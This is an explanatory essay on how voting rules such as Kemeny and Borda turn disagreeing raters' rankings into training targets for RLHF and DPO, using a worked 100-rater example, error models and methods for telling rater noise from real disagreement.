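# Consensus rankings as alignment training targets: what they estimate, how robust they are and what they leave out

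## From raters' rankings to a training target

A consensus ranking is a single ranking of several items that stands in for many separate rankings and is derived from them by a stated rule. Voting theory offers several such rules, the best known of which are more than two centuries old. Developers of large language models need these rules, or another way to combine judgements, because they train their models on raters' judgements of the models' responses, and the raters, who may be people or other models, disagree. The training target is whatever the developer finally trains on, which may be a ranking, a set of labels or a set of scores.

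### How preferences become training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare several responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting point. Developers use comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one.

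The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. That probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when y leads by one point. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

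Reinforcement learning can turn a narrow preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this stage in closed form: it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly the optimisation favours high scores. With β at 10, a lead of 0.3 in score multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 20.

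Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score with a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability under the language model. This is simpler to run, but it doesn't address disagreement among raters, because one model still has to fit everyone's choices.

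*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes a common recipe in which developers generate a few responses per prompt and raters label either one pair or all the pairs. Four responses make six pairs, and a rater who ranks all four has compared every pair. In the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked responses this way for 5 to 20 prompts each, on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The rater can also be a language model, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), where developers sampled four responses per prompt, had another model score them, and passed the best and the worst to DPO as a pair. A single judge leaves no visible disagreement to merge, but its scores don't show what other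 raters would have preferred.

### One hundred raters, three responses

Suppose 100 raters rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Sixty report BAC, meaning B is best and C is worst, and forty report ACB. The full collection of rankings is called the *profile*. This example scales up one from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), in which five people rank three colours.

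A natural way to summarize a profile is to count how many raters prefer each response in every pair. B beats A by 60 to 40, and beats C by the same margin because the 40 rank B last. A beats C by 100 to 0. These *pairwise majorities* make B the *Condorcet winner*, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

A profile need not have a Condorcet winner. If three raters report ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, so some majority will disagree with part of any order the developer picks. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a profile without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. If no pair ties, every response loses to some other response, so we can keep moving from each response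 to one that beats it. Because there are finitely many responses, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle. The converse is false, because a profile can have both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the other responses.

Counting heads gives three separate verdicts. To get a whole order out of a profile, it helps to have a measure of how far apart two orders are. The *Kendall distance* is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. BAC and ACB disagree about A and B and about B and C, and agree about A and C, so their distance is 2 out of a possible 3. The *Kemeny ranking* is the order with the smallest total distance to all the raters' rankings. With three responses there are only six candidates to try:

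| Order | Distance to BAC | Distance to ACB | Total over 60 and 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ACB | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| BCA | 1 | 3 | 180 |
| CBA | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| CAB | 3 | 1 | 220 |

Kemeny gives BAC, in line with all three majorities. (On the three-rater cycle it gives a tie between ABC, BCA and CAB, at a total of 4 each.)

The *Borda count* gives a response one point for every response below it in each rater's ranking, so with three responses the points are 2, 1 and 0. A gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points, B gets 60 × 2 = 120 and C gets 40. The Borda ranking is therefore ABC, with B second even though 60 percent of raters rank it first.

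Now delete C and count again. B has 60 points, A has 40, and Borda puts B first.

Including C changes how much each rater's preference between A and B counts, but not the preference itself. The 40 raters who place C between A and B each give A a two-point lead over B, for a total of 80 points. The 60 who place A and B next to each other each give B a one-point lead, for a total of 60, so A wins by 20 points. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a defect because C is an irrelevant alternative and should not affect whether A beats B. The result does look bad when C, which every rater ranks below A, is in the comparison only because the model happened to sample it. A defence would be that a rater who places another response between two others may have a stronger preference between those two, but a ranking alone cannot confirm this.

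### Where the merging happens

A developer may be using a voting rule without having chosen one. Disagreement among raters can be lost at three points between the raters and the trained model, and in the running example, the winning response depends on where it is lost.

The most visible is an explicit rule applied to the rankings before training. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) collected rankings from volunteers and merged them using ranked pairs to train preference models. Ranked pairs takes the pairwise majorities from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts A over C, then B over A and B over C, which gives BAC. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) averaged each response's position across raters to get one crowd order per prompt, which they used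 as a reference for evaluation. In the example, the average positions are 1.6 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.6 for C, which gives ABC, the same order as Borda, because average position is the Borda score on a different scale.

Some teams keep only what most raters agree on. For the benchmark in *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had four language models rank responses, then searched for the longest partial order in which every pair had the support of at least three models. Two human raters checked each result. Under the same three-quarters threshold, the 100 raters would agree only on ranking A over C, and B, the favourite of 60 raters, would not appear in the agreed order. At least one dataset merges judgments without counting votes. In *Cheems* (2025), a set of Chinese preference data, two raters who disagreed had to discuss the case using written guidelines, and unresolved cases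 were escalated as far as the algorithm developers. The result then depends on the guidelines and whoever interprets them last, instead of a voting rule.

Taking a majority vote on each pair is less conspicuous, since it looks like ordinary data cleaning. The MultiPref dataset, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, has four judgements for every pair of responses, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, and its official labels record the majority. About 26 percent of the judgements in the filtered data are ties, which *ResponseRank* left out of both training and evaluation. In the running example, the vote reduces 300 comparisons to three labels: B over A, B over C and A over C. The labels no longer show which verdict was unanimous and which were 60–40. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce their data to majority labels in this way, and a Bradley–Terry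 fit to such labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. B wins two, A one and C none, so the order is BAC.

The developer can also fit the reward model to all 300 comparisons without merging the rankings first. The fitting then merges them, because it gives each response a single score based on all 100 raters' comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show (the proof comes later) that with unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each response any score, the fitted scores put the responses in Borda order, which is ABC in the example.

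The same 100 raters and the same loss function therefore lead to B if preprocessing replaces each pair's labels with the majority vote, and to A otherwise. The way the labels were collected also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit does agree with pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison.

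The developer still has to turn the merged order into training examples. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) distinguishes three ways to do this: keep only the top and bottom responses as a pair, split the ranking into all its pairs, or train on the ranking as a whole. In its experiments, splitting into all pairs took much longer and gave the worst results. In the running example, keeping only the top and bottom responses turns BAC into "B over C", which 40 raters reject, and ABC into "A over C", which no rater rejects. Neither pair compares A with B, the only comparison on which the two consensus orders differ.

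Real data are seldom as tidy as this profile. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the ways in which preference training differs from an election. In the textbook election, voters rank every candidate on a fixed slate, and the goal is to find a winner. In preference training, raters see a small, uneven sample of an unlimited range of responses, few raters see any given response, and the reward model must also score responses that no rater saw. Much of the implicit merging therefore combines the judgments of people who never judged the same pair. The example of the 100 raters shows the merging on one prompt, whereas in an actual dataset it is spread over thousands.

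The rules do not always disagree. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared models trained on differently composed panels of raters, and Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley–Terry scoring all put the same model first and the same model second. In the running example the rules do disagree, and they would still disagree over a range of rater counts. If the two rankings stay the same and only the number of raters holding each changes, Kemeny puts B first when at least 51 of the 100 raters report BAC, while Borda requires at least 67. The two rules therefore choose different winners when 51 to 66 raters report BAC.

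### Three questions about the example

Whether BAC or ABC is the right order, and what "right" means, depends on why the raters disagree. If there is one true order and the raters make errors in reporting it, the question is statistical and the answer depends on how they err. Kemeny, for instance, is the best guess under the Mallows model, in which rankings scatter around a single central order. If the 60 and the 40 want different things, there is no true order to recover, and the developer is choosing between the two groups, even if no one describes it that way. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard reward model assumes the first case, in which all raters share one preference mechanism.

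A small number of changed rankings would reverse either result. Borda would have put B first if seven of the 40 had reported BAC instead, and Kemeny would have put A first if eleven of the 60 had reported ACB. Careless raters could cause changes of this size, and so could a small group with an interest in the outcome.

Under BAC, the 60 raters get exactly the order they reported, while the other 40 have two of their three pairs reversed and their last choice ranked first. Under ABC, all 100 raters have exactly one pair reversed and nobody's last choice comes first, but the total disagreement is higher, at 100 reversed pairs against 80. Kemeny minimises this total regardless of how the reversals are distributed among raters, so it selects BAC.

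## Deciding what the consensus should estimate

An estimand is the real-world quantity that a calculation is meant to estimate. If a pollster asks a thousand people about a new law, the estimand is the share of all voters who support it, and the estimate is the share among the thousand. Developers who merge rankings always get an estimate (BAC under Kemeny, ABC under Borda), but often they haven't decided on an estimand. Four estimands deserve serious consideration, and they don't all lead to the same order for the 100 raters.

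| Estimand | Assumption behind it | Rule that estimates it | Result for the 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true order | One order is correct and raters report it with errors | Kemeny, if the errors follow the Mallows model | BAC |
| The median ranking of a population | Every reversed pair matters equally | Kemeny | BAC |
| The order by average rank or average win rate | Every step in rank matters equally | Borda | ABC |
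| The order by average utility | Strengths of preference are comparable between raters | None that uses rankings alone | A or B first, depending on the strengths |

### A true order seen through error

Suppose that one of two responses, A and B, really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this case in 1785. If raters are right 60 percent of the time, a 60–40 split for B among 100 raters is (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300, times as probable if B is better as it is if A is better. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the answer that makes the observed data most probable, and with two responses it is always the majority's choice.

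For three responses, Condorcet let each rater judge every pair in this way. The most likely true order is then the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) applies this to an example of Condorcet's in which the majorities among 60 raters form a cycle: 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. The order abc agrees with 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 judgements, while bca agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, more than any other order. In effect, the method overrules the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 33 to 27 for a over b. Condorcet's method for more than three options was wrong. Young found the general solution two centuries later, and it coincided with Kemeny's rule (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012, *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*).

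A rater who judges each pair separately can end up in a private cycle, which is not a ranking. The Mallows model rules this out. In the version that Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, describe, the rater starts again whenever the judgements form a cycle. With m responses there are K = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a ranking at Kendall distance d from the true order has K − d pairs right and d wrong. Its probability is therefore proportional to p^(K−d) × (1 − p)^d, which equals p^K × ((1 − p)/p)^d. The factor p^K is the same for every ranking, so it drops out. Writing φ for (1 − p)/p, r for the rater's ranking and σ for the true order gives

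P(r | σ) = φ^(d(r, σ)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A p of 0.9 corresponds to a φ of 0.11, and a p of 0.6 to a φ of 0.67. If the true order is BAC and φ is 0.5, then out of 100 rankings we should expect about 38 BAC, 19 each of ABC and BCA, 10 each of ACB and CBA, and 5 CAB.

The step from this formula to the Kemeny ranking is short:

1. The n raters err independently, so the probability of the whole profile is the product of the separate probabilities. The exponents add, which gives φ^(D(σ)) / Z^n, where D(σ) is the total Kendall distance from σ to all the rankings.
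2. Z is the same whichever order is the true one, because changing σ only relabels the responses. Z^n therefore doesn't affect the comparison between candidate orders.
3. φ is between 0 and 1, so φ^(D(σ)) is largest when D(σ) is smallest.
4. The order with the smallest total distance is, by definition, the Kemeny ranking.

A developer can therefore find the most likely order without knowing how accurate the raters are, but needs to know their accuracy to judge how much confidence that order deserves. BAC has a total distance of 80 and ABC has 100, so BAC is φ^(−20) times as likely as ABC. That is about a million times at φ = 0.5 but only about eight times at φ = 0.9. The derivation also assumes that all raters are equally accurate. If their accuracies differ and are known, Young weights a rater who is right with probability p by log(p/(1 − p)), so a rater who is right 90 percent of the time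 counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time.

Finding the best response is a slightly different problem from finding the whole order. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that Borda sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the single best option. The running example shows how this can happen. If all six orders are equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is best is the sum of the probabilities of BAC and BCA, and the probability that A is best is the sum for ABC and ACB. BAC is the most likely order, but BCA has a total distance of 180, compared with 100 for ABC and 120 for ACB. Once φ passes about 0.98, ABC and ACB together are more likely than BAC and BCA together, so A is more likely than B to be the best response even though BAC is still the most likely order. This happens only when raters judge a pair correctly less than about 50.5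 percent of the time, so it matters mainly for nearly random raters.

The argument that Kemeny gives the best guess depends on the Mallows model of error. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimators under *some* model of error in which raters err independently and in the same way. Every rule that scores responses by their position qualifies, including Borda. For Borda, they let the probability of a ranking be proportional to 2^k, where k is the number of points it gives to the truly best response. Multiplying over raters gives 2 to the power of that response's Borda count, so the response with the highest count is the most likely to be best. With 140 points against 120, A is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as B. The Mallows model with φ = 0.5 gives the same factor in favour of BAC over ABC, so whether the same 100 rankings favour A or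 B depends on how we think raters make mistakes.

Borda's account of error is strange, though. It assumes that raters put the best response first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7, and then order the other two at random. If A were best, only about five raters in seven would rank A over C, but all 100 did. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, suggest that when a rule needs a contrived account of error, one might modify the rule until the account is easier to defend.

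Some rules fail altogether. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, can be a maximum-likelihood estimator of the whole order but not of the winner. The Bucklin rule, which ranks responses by how far down the rankings one must go before more than half the raters have included them, can be neither. Conitzer and Sandholm prove the failures with a simple test. If two batches of rankings each make the same order most likely, the combined data must too, because the likelihoods multiply. A rule that returns one order on both batches and another on the combined data therefore can't be maximum likelihood. (If raters' errors need not be independent, every rule qualifies, since one can simply declare impossible all the profiles on which the rule would be wrong.)

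### The median ranking of a population

Kemeny can also be justified, without assuming a true order, as an estimate of a population's median ranking. This is the order that disagrees with a randomly drawn rater on the fewest pairs, on average. It is called a median because the median of a list of numbers likewise minimises the average distance to them.

The expected number of reversed pairs per rater is the sum, over all pairs, of the share of raters who disagree with the proposed order on that pair. For BAC, the shares are 0.4 for B over A, 0.4 for B over C and 0 for A over C, which add up to 0.8. For ABC, the share for A over B is 0.6 and the other two are unchanged, so the sum is 1.0. These sums are the earlier totals of 80 and 100 divided by the number of raters, so the calculation is the same as for a true order.

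The interpretation depends on whether the consensus estimates a true order or a median. If there is a true order, collecting more rankings in the same 60–40 proportion makes it increasingly certain that the 40% are mistaken. If the target is the median, more raters make it more certain which order reverses the fewest pairs, but raters still disagree with that order on an average of 0.8 pairs, and none of them is wrong.

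This estimand also requires the developer to name the population. The median ranking of a company's paid raters may differ from that of its users, and hiring more of the same raters won't remove the difference. The estimand also counts every reversed pair equally, so ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one is penalized no more than swapping two near-identical paraphrases.

### The order by average rank or win rate

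Borda minimises squared differences in rank instead of reversed pairs. Let r_i(x) be the rank that rater i gives to response x, with 1 the best, and let s(x) be its rank in a proposed order. The quantity minimised is the sum of (s(x) − r_i(x))² over all raters and responses. For each response, the sum over n raters equals the sum of squared differences between the raters' ranks and their average, which doesn't depend on the proposed order, plus n times the squared difference between s(x) and that average. The total is therefore smallest when responses are ordered by average rank, smallest first, which is the Borda order.

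In the running example, the average ranks are 1.6 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.6 for C, and the total of squared differences is 200 for ABC and 240 for BAC. Most of the total for BAC comes from B, which 40 raters put last, two places below its position in BAC. Each of those raters adds four points for B because the differences are squared, so Borda tends not to put a response first when many raters put it last.

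Average win rate gives the same order. A wins 40 percent of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70 percent, while B averages 60 percent and C 20 percent. The average rank is always 1 + (m − 1) × (1 − win rate), so either number determines the other.

A response's win rate depends on the pool of responses it is compared with. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of copies of A and B, plus some copies of C, and a response ties with its own copies. Then A has a higher win rate than B only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. The developer's own model usually generates the pool, so a change in how it samples responses can reverse the order even if no rater's preferences change. Anyone who adopts this estimand should specify the pool of responses as well as the population of raters.

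Condorcet thought Borda's method was absurd. In his example, as Young recounts it, 81 people rank three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and beats Jack easily, yet Borda's method puts Paul first. Condorcet objected that this result depends on Jack, who is irrelevant to the choice between Peter and Paul. But Paul has 39 first places to Peter's 31, and it isn't obvious that a majority of one should decide the winner.

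Assuming that a true order exists can also lead to Borda. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) defines the model for any distance that doesn't depend on the items' labels, including the sum of squared rank differences. With that distance in place of Kendall's, the same four-step derivation shows that the Borda order is the most likely one. This error model is less strange than Conitzer and Sandholm's, since it only requires rankings to become rarer as their squared distance from the true order grows.

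### The order by average utility

None of these estimands depends on how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Ranking responses by average utility would account for this, where a response's utility to a rater is a number for how much it is worth to that rater. If the 60 raters prefer B to A by 1 unit and the 40 prefer A to B by 5, A leads by (40 × 5 − 60 × 1)/100 = 1.4 units on average. If the rankings stay the same but every rater's gap is 1 unit, B leads by 0.2.

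A has the higher average utility if the 40 care more than one and a half times as much as the 60 about the choice between A and B. Counting majorities weights the two groups' preferences equally, which puts B ahead. Borda gives each of the 40 twice the weight because they place C between A and B, and this puts A ahead. When either method is used to estimate average utility, its weighting is a guess, because nobody measured how much each group cares.

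*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no deterministic method can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. The proof needs only two options and two equally large groups of raters. The first option is worth 0 to everyone. In one case, the second is worth 3 to one group and −1 to the other, for an average of 1. In another case, it is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Half the raters prefer the second option in both cases, so the comparisons look the same and the method must return the same scores, which are wrong in at least one case.

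Attaching raters' names to the data wouldn't fix this. In the running example, we could know who submitted each ranking and still not know whether the 40 care five times as much as the others or the same amount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Roughly, this means that all responses must be equally divisive. The running example appears to violate this condition, because B is always first or last while A is never last.

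When the assumption fails, either majority preference or Borda can disagree with average utility. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to see information about a grant for low-income students. That information matters enormously to the minority and is only a small nuisance to the majority, so the majority prefers the response with lower average utility. In another example, the first option has a utility of 10 for 60 percent of people and 0 for the rest, the second has a utility of 3 for 90 percent and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The majority preference between each pair of options agrees with average utility, but Borda wrongly ranks the second option first.

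They also explain that Borda replaces each rater's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, as that rater sees them, and averages the percentiles. If utilities are roughly bell-shaped, percentiles change little at the extremes, so very strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the power of a small group with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues recognise could be dangerous to indulge.

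A developer who wants to estimate average utility has to decide this before collecting data, because no later analysis can recover strengths of preference from rankings. The developer could ask raters for numerical ratings instead, since a least-squares fit to true utilities converges to their average. But one rater's 5 must mean the same as another's, or the raters who spread their scores most widely will have the most influence. Developers who have only rankings can still use distortion bounds, which measure how much average utility a given rule might lose in the worst case.

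### Why the rules often agree

If all the rankings come from a single Mallows model, Kemeny and Borda give the same order once there are enough rankings. When response x is above response y in the true order, each ranking that puts x above y can be matched with the ranking that swaps the two and leaves everything else in place. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the swap adds at least 1 to the Kendall distance from the true order, so the swapped ranking is at most φ times as probable. The ranking that favours x is therefore the more probable one in every matched pair, which means that, over many rankings, a majority of raters will prefer x to y and x will have the better average rank. Because this holds for every pair of responses, majorities and average ranks both reproduce the true order.

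For example, with BAC as the true order and φ = 0.5, 67 percent of raters prefer B to A, 76 percent prefer B to C and 67 percent prefer A to C. The average ranks are 1.57 for B, 2.00 for A and 2.43 for C. Caragiannis and colleagues extend the result to Copeland, ranked pairs and all rules that score by position. They also extend it to any error model, Mallows or not, in which rankings grow rarer with Kendall distance from the true order. However, the rules differ in how many rankings they need. For any number of rankings from a Mallows model, Kemeny with random tie-breaking is at least as likely as any other rule to recover the whole order. Xia, in *Statistical Properties of Social Choice Mechanisms*, proves a similar result for every model that treats the alternatives alike, showing that no rule does better than choosing at random among the most likely orders.

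The swap argument can fail when the raters form groups with different central rankings. It works within each group, but the groups may disagree about which way to swap two responses. The running example is the extreme case, a mixture of two Mallows models with no error, 60 percent centred on BAC and 40 percent on ACB, where the groups disagree about A and B. Average rank takes account of how many places apart each group puts the two responses, and majorities don't. The two measures agree under a single Mallows model but can disagree in a mixture. An eleven-vote profile from Caragiannis and colleagues shows that majorities can also disagree with a whole family of scoring rules. Four people report abc, two bac, three bca and two cab. The majorities give abc, while every rule that gives more points for each higher position puts b first.

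Suppose the raters in both groups also make mistakes, with the same φ. When φ is below about 0.38, most reported rankings still put B above A. Above that, most put A above B, and Kemeny gives ABC, the same as Borda. This happens because errors swap neighbours more easily than responses two places apart. B and A are neighbours for the 60 and two places apart for the 40, so errors reduce the 60's support for B faster than the 40's support for A. The Kemeny ranking of the reported rankings can therefore differ from the Kemeny ranking of what raters would report without mistakes, however many raters there are. A developer who wants the median of people's considered preferences can't assume that errors will cancel out.

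The profile suggests that a single Mallows model is inadequate. If BAC were the true order, ABC would be more common than ACB because it is closer to BAC, but forty raters reported ACB and none reported ABC. Real profiles seldom distinguish error from disagreement this clearly. When raters don't share one central ranking, Vitelli and colleagues fit a mixture of Mallows models and estimate a separate consensus for each group, which changes the estimand from one order to several.

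### Noisy evidence or legitimate disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether the first estimand belongs in alignment. Some treat rankings as noisy evidence about a correct answer. Others think that people's values simply differ, and that a rule for combining them should be judged by whether it meets stated requirements, known as *axioms*.

The case for treating rankings as evidence is strongest where people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Young's examples are jurors deciding whether a defendant is guilty and central bankers deciding whether raising interest rates will help growth. Many prompts are similar. When raters disagree about which of two proofs is valid or which summary is accurate, some of them are wrong, and the disagreement doesn't reflect different values. The statistical approach also makes its assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. Conitzer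 and Sandholm argue that once we know the account of error behind a rule, we can replace that account and derive a better rule. That is hard to do with a rule chosen because it seems fair.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) accept the statistical approach where a common truth exists, but argue that in alignment people can have "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". If the 40 want something else from a response, their rankings are not errors. Ge and colleagues propose checking rules against axioms instead. One axiom, *Pareto optimality*, requires the consensus to prefer one response to another if every rater does. Another, *pairwise majority consistency*, requires that if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, the consensus must be that order. They find that common ways of fitting reward models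 can violate both.

This objection seems right for questions of value, but axioms may not settle the choice either. In the running example, Pareto optimality requires only that A be above C, which leaves BAC, ABC and ACB. Pairwise majority consistency selects only BAC, but anyone who objects to BAC because it puts 40 raters' last choice first will object to the axiom for the same reason. More generally, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that impossibility theorems show no rule can satisfy every reasonable axiom, and that when a set of axioms is satisfiable, many rules may satisfy it.

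Young thinks the two sides are closer than they look. He shows that a slightly weakened form of the requirement that irrelevant alternatives not matter leads to the same rule as Condorcet's model of error. This is a good argument for Kemeny's rule, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about what the rule's output means. A developer who believes that 40 raters made a mistake can train on BAC without misgivings. If the developer believes instead that those raters were outvoted, they may want to accommodate them, for example with a model that can answer in more than one way.

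Berker and colleagues propose a way to choose the rule without taking either side. They split the raters at random into two halves, apply each candidate rule to both, and keep the rule whose two outputs differ least on average. In their experiments with data from known statistical models, this method picks the maximum-likelihood rule when it can. In the running example it would pick Kemeny, because by a normal approximation the two halves differ on about 0.09 pairs under Kemeny and 0.18 under Borda. But if 55 raters had reported BAC instead of 60, it would pick Borda, because 55 percent is close to the point where Kemeny changes its answer and far from the point where Borda does. The method is useful to someone who wants a result that another panel would reproduce. But it doesn't show whether the minority is mistaken or how much it cares, so a developer still has to choose an estimand.

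## Telling rater error from real disagreement

The right estimand depends on why raters disagree, and one answer per rater can't show why. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick B over A. It could be that 60 people always prefer B and 40 always prefer A, or that all 100 are alike and each picks B with probability 0.6 each time they are asked. Collecting one answer each from more raters wouldn't distinguish these cases, but training on B overrules 40 people in the first case and nobody in the second.

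### Asking the same rater twice

Asking the raters the same question again distinguishes the two panels. In the first panel, every rater repeats their answer. In the second, each rater picks B twice with probability 0.36 and A twice with probability 0.16, so about 52 percent would be expected to give the same answer both times.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a measurement. If a rater picks B with probability p, two answers from that rater differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Two answers from different raters differ with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of p over the panel. The second rate is never lower than the first, and the gap between them is exactly twice the variance of p across raters. It is zero if all raters have the same p, however erratic they are. Here are three panels that all split 60–40:

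| Panel | Different raters disagree | A rater disagrees with themselves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always pick B, 40 always pick A | 48% | 0% | 48 points |
| All pick B with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| 20 always pick B, 80 have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 8 points |

The third panel shows that a forced choice can hide ties, and repeats don't always reveal them. If every rater has no preference 80 percent of the time and picks B otherwise, the repeat rates are the same as in the second panel. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average lean towards one response. Repeats also show how much of the disagreement is stable, and an option to abstain shows what share of answers reflect no strict preference. A developer who wants both numbers has to collect both kinds of data.

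The calculation assumes that a rater's errors on the two occasions are independent. Raters will look more stable than they are if they remember their first answer, or if they always pick the response on the left and the developer doesn't swap the sides on the repeat.

Extreme cases need very few repeats. If all five raters repeat their original answers, the second panel is already unlikely, since it would produce that result only about 4 percent of the time. Measuring the gap precisely on a single prompt takes far more data. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that classifies each prompt by whether its stable disagreement and its share of non-preferences exceed chosen thresholds. When both values lie 0.2 from their thresholds, the rule's 95 percent guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,300 single answers for one prompt. That bound is conservative. In their simulations,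 512 single answers and at most 64 of each richer kind were enough for well-separated cases. Even so, most developers will have to pool repeats across similar prompts.

### Checking the shape of the profile

A ranking of three responses gives three linked comparisons from the same rater, so rankings can reveal groups of raters even without a second round. One way to look for these groups is to fit a single Mallows model and compare its predictions with the observed rankings.

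For the 100 raters, the best-fitting central order is the Kemeny ranking, BAC. The best-fitting φ makes the model's average distance from BAC equal the observed average, which is 0.8. With three responses, that means solving

(2φ + 4φ² + 3φ³) / (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³) = 0.8

which gives a φ of about 0.43. The model then predicts the following numbers of raters:

| Distance from BAC | Orders | Predicted | Observed |
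|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BAC | 43 | 60 |
| 1 | ABC, BCA | 37 | 0 |
| 2 | ACB, CBA | 16 | 40 |
| 3 | CAB | 3 | 0 |

The fit is very poor. A chi-squared test divides the squared gap between each observed and predicted count by the predicted count, then adds up the results. The total here is about 83, and anything above 6 is significant at the 5 percent level. A model with two groups, one reporting BAC and the other ACB, fits the counts exactly.

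Few real profiles will fail this clearly. Suppose the same two groups also make errors, with a φ of 0.5. On average, 100 raters then give 27 BAC, 21 ACB, 19 ABC, 13 BCA, 10 CAB and 10 CBA, which looks much like one noisy group. A chi-squared test on all six orders would detect the difference only about half the time. A profile that passes the check may therefore still contain two groups.

Failing the check doesn't prove that the groups have different values either. If B contained a serious factual error that only 40 raters noticed, those raters would move B from first place to last, changing their ranking from BAC to ACB. The larger group would still rank B first because they had missed the error.

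### Recovering the groups

If one Mallows model doesn't fit, the natural next step is a mixture with one central order per group. The mixture can be recovered from enough full rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2022) traces this to a result by the mathematician Don Zagier. For a given φ, each central order implies a list of probabilities for the rankings, and no list is a weighted sum of the others. So only one set of central orders and weights can produce a given set of long-run frequencies.

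This argument assumes that φ is known and the same for every group. If φ is unknown, the data can't always separate noise from group differences, because any profile can also be described as a mixture of perfectly consistent groups, one for each ranking that appears in it. The six counts above could come from two noisy groups or six perfectly consistent ones. Asking raters to rank the same responses again helps here too. A rater with a φ of 0.5 gives the same ranking of three responses twice 24 percent of the time, while a rater from a perfectly consistent group always does.

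The amount of data needed depends heavily on the noise. When φ is close to 1 and the k groups are equally large, Mao and Wu show that the number of rankings needed to recover the central orders grows as

(1 / (1 − φ))^(2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2)

where ⌊log₂ k⌋ is the logarithm of k to base 2, rounded down. The exponent is 2 for one group, 4 for two or three groups, and 6 for four to seven. Halving 1 − φ, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, therefore multiplies the data needed by about 4 for one group, 16 for two or three, and 64 for four to seven. Longer rankings cost much less. For a fixed number of groups, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

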